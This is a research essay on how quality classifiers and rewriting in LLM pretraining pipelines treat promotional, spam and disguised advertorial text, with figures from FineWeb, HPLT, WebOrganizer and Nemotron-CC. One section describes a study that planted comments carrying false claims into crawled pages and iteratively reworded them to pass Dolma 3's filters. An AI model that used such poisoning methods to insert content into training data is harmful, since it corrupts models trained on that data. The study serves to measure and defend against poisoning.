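Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much presentation affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The rewriting lifted roughly 5% to 7% of pages over the threshold of 3, depending on the classifier. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas they checked.

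In one example, an enthusiastic review of a chocolate and rose tea scored 0.52. A rewritten version still contained only one person's opinion, but it reported that "a user" described the tea as one of the most perfect they had ever had, and it scored 2.76. That rounds to 3, which is high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu.

Rewriting made almost no difference to another page's score because it was already high, at 4.17. The page reads like a shop listing for a worksheet on binary code. It calls the worksheet a "perfect" activity and lists occasions for using it. The listing has no sign of dishonesty, but it shows that promotional text can get a high educational score if the product is educational.

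The ratings themselves are part of the problem. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages. Their results show a preference for a style that a seller can imitate, but not how much advertising benefits from it, because they didn't analyse promotional pages separately.

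The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier is also limited to 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. The deceptive advertorials that Papadogiannakis and colleagues studied usually had their disclaimers near the end, so on longer pages the disclaimer would normally fall outside that limit. Unless developers split the page into pieces, a disclaimer there could not affect the score.

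### The highest of three scores: Nemotron-CC

Classifiers with different targets select very different pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% got that rating from both. The overlap should have been much larger if both classifiers measured even roughly the same quality.

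Su and colleagues at Nvidia used this disagreement to keep more data. They combined the DCLM classifier with two educational classifiers, which they trained much like FineWeb-Edu's but on ratings from other language models. Each classifier sorts the crawl into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. An advertorial in groups 6 and 8 on the educational classifiers but group 19 on DCLM's gets a 19. Low scores on the other classifiers don't reduce the final score, so a seller's page only has to score well on one of the three.

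To turn the 20 groups into quality tiers, Su and colleagues gave a partly trained model extra training on each group and compared its results on nine benchmarks. The top tier contains only group 19, which holds 12.6% of the tokens. Three classifiers in perfect agreement would put 5% of pages in that group, and three unrelated ones would put about 14% there. (The comparison is rough, because one figure counts tokens and the others count pages.)

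Su and colleagues also found that rule-based filters, along with a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia and books, removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. In their test, models with 8 billion parameters scored 54.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, when all the text was filtered, 55.5% when none was, and 57.5% when only the lower-quality text was. The researchers therefore exempted high-scoring pages from the filters.

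This decision weakens the filtering of persuasive writing, because the rules remove some sales copy for its capitals and repeated order lines. An advertorial that opens with a good explanation and ends with "ORDER YOUR TEA TODAY!" several times could fail FineWeb's repetition rule, but a high classifier score would exempt it from such rules in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues did not report how much of the 18.1% was promotional. Much of that text may have been useful but oddly formatted, such as lists and tables.

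### Removing the bad or finding the good?

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether a classifier works by finding pages that resemble its good examples, in a study at Apple first posted in October 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, as the ordinary text. They trained classifiers on several sets of good examples, including DCLM's combination, a collection of maths pages, and questions from a school science test called ARC-Easy. For each classifier, they trained models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the corpus, keeping only the highest-scoring text each time.

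Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, although with the maths examples accuracy fell once the slice became too small. If the filtered pages were becoming more like the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. With every set except ARC-Easy, the models' predictions improved at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained on strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the good examples than models trained on unfiltered text.

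The log-odds formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one kind of page makes up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, and another makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The first is far more typical of the good examples, but it scores only 0.67, while the second scores 0.91. A page can therefore reach the top by being unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't very typical of the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is mainly valuable for removing bad data at scale.

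Their most striking result may mainly show that a strict filter beats a loose one. They built a large "high-quality" set from the top 20% of the web according to one classifier, then used that set as the good examples for training a second classifier. A model trained on the second classifier's top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the high-quality set itself. They present this as evidence that filtered data can beat the data it was meant to imitate, but the high-quality set was itself loosely filtered web text.

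Classifiers also learn accidental features of their examples. Documents in OpenOrca, one set of examples, are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. In Gururangan and colleagues' tests, the GPT-3 classifier gave long pages higher scores. Length is a poor measure of quality, but favoring long pages would help advertorials, and favoring short ones would help brief sales copy.

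Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores form a general scale of quality. They first degraded data by scrambling the word order of some documents. Models trained on cleaner mixtures usually did better on the more scrambled mixtures than models trained on those mixtures directly, so the cleaner data was better in a fairly general sense. Slices of data selected by a quality classifier showed no such consistent order. When the classifier used OpenOrca as its examples of good text, models trained on pages with average scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than models trained on that 5% did.

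The models were small and nobody labelled the pages as promotional or manipulative, but the results still bear on what "quality" means here. Developers choose examples of good text and filtering thresholds mostly by results on benchmarks, which largely test knowledge and reasoning. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether strict filtering is essential when developers have plenty of computing power and little data.

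### What the mechanism predicts

None of these targets directly rewards honesty or disclosure. Honest text may score better on average, since encyclopaedias and good forum answers are more accurate than much of the web, but a seller can copy their style without copying their accuracy. The following predictions for the tea texts are inferences from how the classifiers work, and nobody has tested them by running the texts through the classifiers.

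| Text | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spam | Low | Low | Explains nothing and has no proper sentences |
| High-pressure sales page | Low | Low | Uses common shopping vocabulary and teaches nothing |
| Honest product description | Low | Low | Uses similar vocabulary and contains only a few facts |
| Night-shift worker's story | Uncertain | Low | Fluent, but neither an answer nor a lesson |
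| Explanatory advertorial | High | Medium to high | Answers a question and includes school biology |

Classifiers are likely to score the honest description lower than the advertorial with the invented trial. If the predictions are right, classifiers reduce promotional writing overall, but the promotional writing that they keep is more likely to look like teaching.

To find out whether a classifier amplifies a particular kind of page, researchers would need to know what share of the text on those pages it keeps. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's text, so its classifier amplified explanatory advertorials if it kept more than about 9% of the text in them.

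## How much promotional writing is left after filtering?

Estimates of how much filtered web text is promotional range from about 2% to 37%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and what their labels cover, so the figures cannot simply be averaged or ranked.

The lowest estimate comes from Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), who labelled lines from FineWeb in *FinerWeb-10BT* and put 2.23% of them in a category for promotional and spam content. Higher figures come from HPLT, a series of multilingual corpora that a European research consortium built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, and *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. Both versions have register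 labels, including "informational persuasion", which covers advertisements and commercial sites. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 page formats with a system called WebOrganizer.

| Corpus | Filters already applied | Unit | Label | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, sample of 20,000 documents | Blocklist, rules, deduplication | Lines | Promotional and spam content | 2.23% |
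| HPLT v2, English | At least extraction and deduplication | Documents | Informational persuasion and no other register | 10.8% |
| HPLT v2, English, before final cleaning | Extraction and deduplication | Tokens | Informational persuasion | About 421 billion |
| HPLT 3.0, seven European languages | Extraction, deduplication, rule-based score | Documents | Informational persuasion | 31–37% |
| WebOrganizer's Common Crawl sample | RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication | Tokens | Product pages | 11.5% |
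| WebOrganizer's Common Crawl sample | RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication | Tokens | Spam or advertisements | 2.2% |

### Promotional lines in FineWeb

Henriksson and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 consecutive lines at a time and had it mark each line as clean or describe what was wrong with it. This produced 547 descriptions. The researchers discarded the rarest descriptions and any that mostly applied to good text, and counted the lines with those descriptions as clean. They used a second model to help group the remaining 382 descriptions into eight kinds of low-quality text.

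Of the 328,472 lines, 86.2% were clean and 7,339 (2.2%) were promotional or spam. Promotional and spam lines made up about one in six of the low-quality lines, a smaller share than formatting errors or bibliographic references.

Two people then checked the model's labels on 726 lines from 50 documents. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 for one and 0.60 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If promotional lines were as common in this sample as they were overall, only about 16 of the 726 would be promotional, too few to show how reliable that label is. The checkers also saw the model's label before deciding whether to correct it, which may have raised agreement.

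A bigger limitation is that the researchers treated continuous, human-written text from the main part of a page as high quality. They wanted to remove clutter such as menus, code and copyright notices, so a sentence like "By the ninth night I was sleeping through", from an advertisement for tea, would presumably pass as clean. The 2.23% is therefore closer to a measure of sales clutter than of all text written to sell.

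### Commercial registers in HPLT

In HPLT, a classifier gives each document a separate certainty score for each register and assigns every register that reaches a threshold, which Burchell and colleagues set at 0.4 for English. Informational persuasion was the only main register for 10.8% of documents, and another 23.6% had more than one register. The share with any persuasion label is therefore between 10.8% and 34.4%.

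That mixed group matters here because an advertorial deliberately combines a narrative with an advertisement. The night-shift worker's story would fall among the 23.6% if the classifier labelled it as both, but would count as non-promotional if the classifier labelled it only as a narrative.

Changing the threshold could move the 10.8% in either direction. Suppose a page scores 0.6 for persuasion and 0.45 for opinion. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would change its label from both registers to persuasion alone. A page that scores 0.45 for persuasion and less for everything else would lose its persuasion label. The classifier also makes many mistakes, with an average F1 score of 77% across the five languages used to train it.

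Myntti and colleagues counted about 421 billion tokens of informational persuasion in the English data, roughly as much as news (404 billion). They used the version from before the final cleaning rules, because those rules might remove more of some registers than others. The nine main registers total about 2.85 trillion tokens, so persuasion would be about 15%. That share is only a rough estimate, because one subregister is larger than the register it belongs to, so the categories can't all follow the same counting rule.

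The shares in HPLT 3.0 are much higher. Oepen and colleagues report that informational persuasion makes up 31% of documents in German, 32% in French and Dutch, 33% in Danish, 36% in Polish and Slovak, and 37% in Czech. In large European languages, it is often at least as common as narrative text, and a subregister called "description with intent to sell" is especially prominent. If these figures include documents with several registers, they should be compared with the English range of 10.8% to 34.4% rather than with 10.8% alone, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

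Deduplication may also have raised the commercial share. In the second version of HPLT, the most common subregisters were blogs and encyclopaedia articles. Oepen and colleagues think the change probably came from removing duplicates across the whole collection instead of within each crawl, which deleted many repeated copies of Wikipedia pages. Deduplication seems to have had a similar effect on FineWeb's 2013 crawl. But the third version of HPLT also draws on far more Common Crawl data, so deduplication may not be the only cause.

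### Crude spam that remains

Register labels are a poor measure of crude spam, but the HPLT teams also had people read random documents. For HPLT 3.0, readers marked text as unnatural if it consisted of search-engine word lists, large amounts of boilerplate or obvious machine translation. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural documents was 0–5% for English, 5–13% for German, 10–21% for French and 24–30% for Czech. Judgements varied a lot between readers. Of two people who read Czech documents, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other 1%.

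Common phrases also point to leftover spam. "Online casino" appears 13 million times in the Dutch data, and the French for "dating site" appears 100 million times in the French data. Neither count gives the share of pages affected, since a single spam page may repeat its phrase dozens of times. In some languages, Oepen and colleagues found such phrases more prominent than in the previous version of the data.

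Some spam filtering happens before developers download anything. When Burchell and colleagues inspected the previous version, documents from newer Common Crawl snapshots were about half as likely to be unnatural as documents from older snapshots or from the Internet Archive. They suggest this is because Common Crawl began to prioritise sites by harmonic centrality in 2017, which scores sites highly if many others can reach them through a short chain of links. This should reduce spam from isolated sites, but not advertorials on a well-known newspaper's website.

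### Why the estimates differ

The 10.8% figure for HPLT's English documents is nearly five times the 2.23% figure for FineWeb's lines, but both could be true of the same corpus. For example, a corpus might have 100 documents of 16 lines each, about the average length in the FineWeb sample. If 11 of the documents are sales pages and a line labeller flags three lines in each, such as "Order now" and "Free delivery", then 11% of the documents are promotional, but only 33 of the 1,600 lines are, or 2.1%.

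The FineWeb figure doesn't measure what share of documents contain promotion. That share would be 37% if every flagged line came from a different document, and far lower if the lines came in long blocks from a few documents.

The labels also have different criteria. A line in FineWeb counts as promotional only if it looks unsuitable for training, whereas a document in HPLT counts if its overall purpose is commercial persuasion, however clean its prose. The honest description of the tea would probably be labelled clean in the first scheme and promotional in the second. WebOrganizer's "product page" label is broader still in one respect, because it includes university course descriptions, but it excludes product catalogues, which belong to a separate format for listings.

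Some of the variation reflects real differences in the text. Idahl and colleagues applied their commercial-bias scale to FineWeb2 pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish, all processed through the same pipeline. Commercial bias and information density varied most across the languages, while educational value and reasoning were more uniform. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to what each language's web contains. If they are right, a single filtering threshold would leave more commercial text in some languages than in others.

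### Before and after two quality classifiers

All the figures so far describe what remains at one point in a pipeline. Wettig and colleagues come closest to comparing text before and after filtering. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, then applied RefinedWeb's rules and removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. From these they selected two sets of about 30 billion tokens each, one with the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highest and the other with the pages that DCLM's classifier scored highest.

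To label pages by format, Wettig and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct classify 80,000 pages by style, purpose and origin, then trained a small model to reproduce its labels. The small model assigned each page exactly one format based on its text and web address. The table shows the share of tokens in selected formats, along with enrichment ratios that they calculated from unrounded shares.

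| Page format | After rules | FineWeb-Edu selection | Ratio | DCLM selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 0.4 | 2.8% | 0.2 |
| Spam or advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| News from an organisation | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.8 | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| "About" page of an organisation | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| "About" page of a person | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
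| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 0.7 | 26.0% | 1.1 |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 0.5 | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 2.1 | 11.0% | 1.7 |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 1.9 | 5.1% | 1.4 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 4.2 | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.2 |

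Both classifiers sharply reduce the share of openly promotional pages. Product pages and spam together fall from 13.7% of the text to 4.6% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 4.2% with DCLM's. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that quality classifiers reduce the share of ordinary commercial text, as their training examples would suggest. At 4%, a trillion-token corpus would still contain 40 billion tokens of such text.

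Both classifiers kept about 15% of all the text, but DCLM's kept more of the spam than FineWeb-Edu's. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 5% of the text on product pages and 3% of the text labelled as spam or advertisements. DCLM's kept about 4% of the text on product pages and nearly 10% of the spam. Spam therefore rose from 16% of the openly promotional text before filtering to 33% in the DCLM selection, although it fell as a share of all the text.

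This is surprising because keyword spam looks nothing like a good answer to a question. RefinedWeb's rules may have already removed the most repetitive spam, leaving a larger share of fluent text. The label also covers keyword stuffing, short advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose, and the last group may account for much of what DCLM's classifier kept. Wettig and colleagues don't break the format down by type of page.

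The topics of the selected pages are only weak evidence of how much promotional writing remains. DCLM's classifier raised the share of adult content from 1.1% to 1.3%, while FineWeb-Edu's cut it almost to zero. DCLM's also raised the share of pages about games, a topic that includes gambling, from 3.0% to 4.7%. Some spam may have passed the filter in those topics, but most of the growth in games could just as easily be discussion of video games.

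Small shares are also sensitive to labelling errors. Llama was at least 75% confident about the format of 79% of pages. On those pages, the small model agreed with Llama 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. If the small model wrongly marked three in every thousand tokens of ordinary text as spam, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.5% left in the FineWeb-Edu selection. The fall in product pages is far too large to come from errors of that size.

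### Businesses and individuals

FineWeb-Edu's classifier barely reduces organisations' "about" pages and cuts their news, which includes press releases and company blog posts, by about a quarter, while DCLM's classifier removes most of both. These formats include pages from universities, public agencies and charities as well as companies, but organisations' "about" pages may contain self-promotion, according to WebOrganizer's definition.

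FineWeb-Edu's classifier cuts the "about" pages of individuals much more than those of organisations, with ratios of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. It also removes nearly all user reviews. A company's page about itself is therefore much more likely to survive than a customer's review of its product. DCLM's classifier, by contrast, keeps reviews and personal pages at a higher rate than organisations' pages.

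*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied self-descriptions on a larger scale, covering ten filters. According to Wettig and colleagues, it used what website creators wrote about themselves to measure how filters amplify or suppress text by topic, region and occupation. It predates WebOrganizer's comparison and concerns who wrote a page more than whether the page was selling something.

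### What benchmarks favour

Wettig and colleagues also looked for the best mix of formats without using a quality classifier. They trained 512 small models on different mixes, then fitted a statistical model to predict which mix would do best on MMLU and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage. The predicted best mix for both reduced product pages to 5.3%, less than half their original share, and reduced spam and user reviews almost to zero.

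Developers who care only about these benchmarks therefore have a reason to remove open promotion, but also to keep more of some formats that sellers can use, such as listicles, which rose from 3.1% to 5.7% in the predicted mix. An article called "The ten best teas for sleep" could be an honest comparison or an advertisement for one of the teas.

### The manipulative share

None of the studies cited here measures how much of the remaining text is manipulative. Like the commercial-bias scale, the other labels include honest selling and can miss disguised promotion. WebOrganizer would label both the honest description of the tea and the page claiming that it ends insomnia as product pages. It would probably label the night-shift worker's story as a personal blog. It might label the advertorial with the invented trial as a knowledge article because of its neutral style, although that format is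 meant for moderated platforms and reputable sources.

Product pages and spam could therefore fall while disguised promotion rises. Seven of the formats in the table could easily hide it: personal blogs, comment sections, nonfiction writing, tutorials, knowledge articles, listicles and question-and-answer forums. Together they grow from 48.9% of the text to 60.2% in the FineWeb-Edu selection and 67.1% in the DCLM selection.

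Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of the text in these seven formats is disguised promotion, both before and after selection.

| Kind of promotion | After rules | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (product pages and spam) | 13.7% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Disguised (assumed) | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Total | 16.1% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Disguised, as a share of all promotion | 15% | 40% | 44% |

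Total promotion would fall by about half, but disguised promotion would grow by 23% in one selection and 37% in the other. This would happen even if the classifiers scored disguised promotion no higher than other blogs and articles, because they give those formats higher scores.

The assumption of 5% on both sides could be wrong in either direction, since a classifier might keep advertorials more or less often than other articles. Wettig and colleagues tested how much the choice of pages within formats matters by copying each selection's mix of topics and formats but picking pages at random within each combination. Models trained on the copies gained 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on benchmarks, but only 35% of DCLM's. For DCLM in particular, much of the benefit comes from which blogs and articles the classifier chooses, and the format labels don't show whether it chooses honest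 ones.

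## Do filters and rewriting favour polished manipulation over crude spam?

The format labels in the previous section can't separate an honest blog post from a planted one, so they don't show whether polish helps a manipulative page. A direct test would run polished and crude versions of the same sales pitch through one filter and compare how many pass. None of the studies below did exactly that, but several come close. They suggest that better writing somewhat raises a page's chances of passing, although most openly promotional pages still score badly. Disguised promotion may gain more after filtering, when a language model rewrites the page.

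### Commercial pages in Nemotron-CC's top tier

Nemotron-CC sorts its pages into five quality tiers by the highest of three classifier scores. Idahl and colleagues labelled 10,000 pages from each tier with propella-1. On average, pages in higher tiers were better written and had less padding. But the "high" tier still contained pages with heavy commercial bias, pages of pure marketing, and pages that were incomplete or had little information. They chart how common each problem was in every tier but give no percentages in the text. Their account shows that commercial pages reach the top tier, but it doesn't show that the classifiers favour them.

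Plenty of ordinary sales copy does get the lowest quality rating. On a discussion page for the paper by Su and colleagues, a user posted some near-duplicate pages from the corpus. Those tagged "low" included a carpet cleaner's advertisement and listings for a rental flat in Phnom Penh and a €2.5 million villa. A programmer's question about a software component was tagged "high". The user chose the pages because they were duplicates, so they are only illustrations.

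Some commercial websites do much better. For one 2021 crawl, Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 websites with the most pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality, and did the same for DCLM's. Amazon was on both lists, while adidasshoesoutletwholesale.com was only on FineWeb-Edu's. The paper prints only 20 of the 632 websites unique to FineWeb-Edu's list, including this one.

The paper doesn't show what was on the shoe site's pages. They may have been copied articles, which spammers sometimes use to attract visitors from search engines. If so, each article's score may have been reasonable, since the classifier scores a page's text and not the site's purpose.

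### What a falling commercial share would mean

Suppose the audit showed that commercial pages become steadily rarer from the bottom tier to the top. This would be evidence against the classifiers amplifying commercial writing as a whole, but they could still amplify the well-written part of it. In the table below, the tier sizes come from Su and colleagues, and all other figures are invented.

| Tier | Share of corpus | Well-written commercial text | Badly written commercial text | All commercial text |
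|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12.6% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Medium-high | 11.5% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| Medium | 46.2% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| Medium-low | 20.4% | 3% | 22% | 25% |
| Low | 9.2% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 17.5% |
| Enrichment ratio in the high tier | | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The classifiers suppress commercial text overall. It falls from 40% of the bottom tier to 6% of the top tier, where its enrichment ratio is 0.34. But they amplify well-written commercial text by 30%, from 3.9% of the corpus to 5% of the top tier.

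Even then, the classifiers might not favour advertising. If well-written pages of all kinds had an enrichment ratio of 3, well-written commercial pages with a lower ratio would be kept less often than other pages of similar quality. A researcher would need to compare them with both crude advertisements and equally well-written honest pages.

The propella-1 labels make this possible because they rate writing quality and commercial bias separately. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for about 156 million Nemotron-CC pages, all from the high-quality part of the corpus. Anyone could use these to count the well-written commercial pages in that part, but an enrichment ratio also requires labels for the other tiers. The largest propella-1 model labels 27 pages a second on one H100 chip, so it could label 50,000 pages from those tiers in about half an hour.

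The medium tier holds about five times as much text as the low tier, so a researcher who takes equal samples from each tier needs to weight them by size to get a baseline for the whole corpus. Su and colleagues also applied rule-based filters to the lower tiers but not to the top one. In a sample from the finished corpus, the lower tiers would already have lost some of their crude sales pages, so the commercial share would fall less from the bottom tier to the top than it would if only the classifiers had been used.

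### Planted comments

Promotion can also reach a corpus as a short passage on someone else's page. To estimate how often such passages survive filtering, Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They planted question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words in saved copies of the pages, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models.

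| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filtering stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The final figure of 0.13% (0.15% in the paper's introduction) assumes a planted comment on every page that has comments. It is a share of the pages crawled, not the share of the finished corpus that contains planted text.

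Filters remove many pages for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The English-language filters remove about 60% of the pages that reach them, and they remove a page in Polish whether or not its comments promote anything.

Pages with their original comments passed the three filtering stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues concluded that planting text made no significant difference. With the original pages as the baseline, the enrichment ratio for planted text is 0.76. The filters therefore did not favour pages with planted comments, and if the difference is real, they removed those pages more often.

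Rewording the planted comments did not significantly improve their survival either. The researchers had a language model revise them over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived. The comments in this test contained false claims about facts, public figures and AI models instead of product promotion, but the filters don't check for either kind of content.

This might look like evidence that polish makes no difference. But the filters score whole pages, so a comment of about 38 words has little influence on the result. In the simplified fastText classifier described earlier, a page's log-odds are the average of its words' weights. Suppose a page has 1,000 words, the 962 original words have an average weight of +0.5, and the 38 planted words have an average of −1:

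(962 × 0.5 + 38 × (−1)) ÷ 1,000 = 0.443

The planted words lower the page's score from 0.62 to 0.61, so even a perfect rewrite of the comment could raise it by little more than 0.01. On a page of only 100 words, the same comment would lower the average to −0.07 and the score to 0.48, so its wording would matter much more.

One page that passed the filters in the study contained a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored only about 0.003 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1, but the threshold for its topic was about 0.00001, which is so low that a page hardly needs to resemble good text to pass.

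The experiment therefore shows that document-level filters can miss a planted passage. It provides much weaker evidence about advertorials, because the whole page is promotional and its style affects the whole score.

### Filters that score style

Su and colleagues informally read samples from Nemotron-CC's tiers and found more noise and errors in low-scoring pages, and generally good writing and formatting in high-scoring ones. But good writing often goes with good content, so Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's Wikipedia-style rewrites, described earlier, are better evidence that style alone can raise a score.

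Some systems rate style explicitly. QuRating, a 2024 system, scores text on four qualities, one of which is writing style. As Idahl and colleagues describe it, a language model compares pairs of texts, and QuRating uses the results to rate a corpus of 260 billion tokens. A standard way to turn such comparisons into scores is to assume that

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s*B − *s*A))

where *s*A and *s*B are the two texts' scores. If A scores one point higher than B, it should win about 73% of comparisons. With a two-point lead, it should win about 88%.

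A judge that scores only style is likely to score a skilled sales letter higher than a clumsy but honest product description. A developer who kept only text with high style scores would therefore probably favour polished manipulation over crude spam. Scoring style and facts separately also makes this easier to notice, because the developer could look for pages that score well on style and badly on facts, which a single quality score would hide.

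Perplexity filters have a similar weakness. Idahl and colleagues warn that "fluent nonsense scores well" with them.

Text written with a chatbot's help may score even higher. Idahl and colleagues note that language models acting as judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own output, which may have skewed their labels. The same preference could affect FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two similar ones behind Nemotron-CC, since all three were trained on language models' ratings. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on machine-written answers, so it may reward the style even more directly. A seller who asks a chatbot to tidy up an advertorial might therefore raise its score without trying to. This is an inference from how the classifiers were trained, and the effect could be small.

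### What rewriting does to a sales pitch

Some developers also use language models to rephrase the pages they choose, an approach that became popular after a 2024 method called WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). In WRAP, a model paraphrases web text in the style of a cleaner source, such as Wikipedia. The model doesn't need to be large, because it only has to restate information already on the page.

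Su and colleagues used this method on Nemotron-CC's lowest tier. Their prompt asks for a varied paraphrase in high-quality English, like sentences on Wikipedia, and doesn't ask the model to remove advertising or check claims. The paper prints no advertisement before and after rewriting, but the sales page for the sleep tea shows what could happen. In the requested style, its claims about permanent damage, a lasting cure and the last seven boxes might read:

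> Insomnia causes permanent damage to health. The tea provides a lasting cure for the condition. Seven boxes remain at the current price, which is available for a limited time.

Most of the pressure is gone. The text no longer addresses a tired reader at 3 a.m., and the ten-minute deadline is now a dull detail. But the false claim of a cure remains, and it now reads more like a fact. "Our tea" is now "the tea", which removes a clue that a seller wrote the page. By the opening section's definition, the new version exploits readers' weaknesses less and misleads about as much, but its purpose is harder to see.

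Rewriting could also polish crude spam. A model might turn a list of search phrases into "Sleep tea is available online in the United Kingdom and the United States", which is harmless but still promotional. Nemotron-CC runs rule-based filters on the low tier before rewriting, which should remove much of the worst keyword spam.

Su and colleagues rewrote about 403 billion tokens of low-tier text into 336 billion, or 83% of the original length. The output was therefore much longer than a summary would be and could have kept most of the original claims. Replacing the low-quality originals with rewritten pages raised average benchmark scores by 1.5 points, though scores on some tests fell slightly. Su and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have introduced misinformation, but they did not check whether the new text was accurate or faithful to the original.

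Graf and colleagues tested more directly what survives rewriting by planting several kinds of text in pages that had passed all the quality filters. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite each page, about a paragraph at a time, using a WRAP-style prompt. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 pages, as judged by another language model. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of 257 pages, and questions repeated word for word survived in 1.0% of 310.

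The contrast is large but unsurprising, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep meaning and fix garbled text. Random characters promote nothing, so the contrast doesn't show that rewriting favours polished promotion over crude promotion. It also doesn't show that rewriting amplifies brand claims. Rewriting removed about a third of them, and the study gives no survival rate for ordinary claims on the same pages. Brand claims would make up a smaller share of all claims after rewriting if 90% of ordinary claims survived, and a larger share if only half did.

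The claim survived in its question-and-answer format in 34.3% of the pages, and without that format, presumably as ordinary prose, in another 31.0%. A reader might be suspicious of a comment that asks which of two brands is better and immediately names a winner, but the same claim is easier to miss in the middle of an encyclopaedic paragraph.

### How rewriting multiplies the top tier

Rewriting also changes how much each tier contributes to the corpus. Su and colleagues made five kinds of new text from high-tier pages but one from low-tier pages, and did not rewrite the middle tiers. The full corpus contains both the originals and the rewrites, so we can calculate how each tier's share changed.

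| Tier | Original text, billion tokens | With rewrites, billion tokens | Share before | Share after | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 553 | 2,090 | 12.6% | 33.4% | 2.6 |
| Three middle tiers | 3,421 | 3,421 | 78.2% | 54.7% | 0.70 |
| Low | 402 | 738 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 1.3 |

An advertorial that reaches the top tier can therefore appear in up to six forms, while an honest article of middling quality appears in one. Low-tier sales copy also gains a little. These ratios would apply directly to commercial text only if rewriting kept it equally commercial, and with some of the prompts it probably doesn't.

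One high-tier prompt is for extracting knowledge from academic and professional fields and ignoring uninformative content. Another is for condensing the text. Both could remove a call to action, and both produced less text than the Wikipedia-style prompt, which was the only one used on the low tier. The Wikipedia-style prompt was thus the least likely to remove open advertising, which low-tier pages are the most likely to contain.

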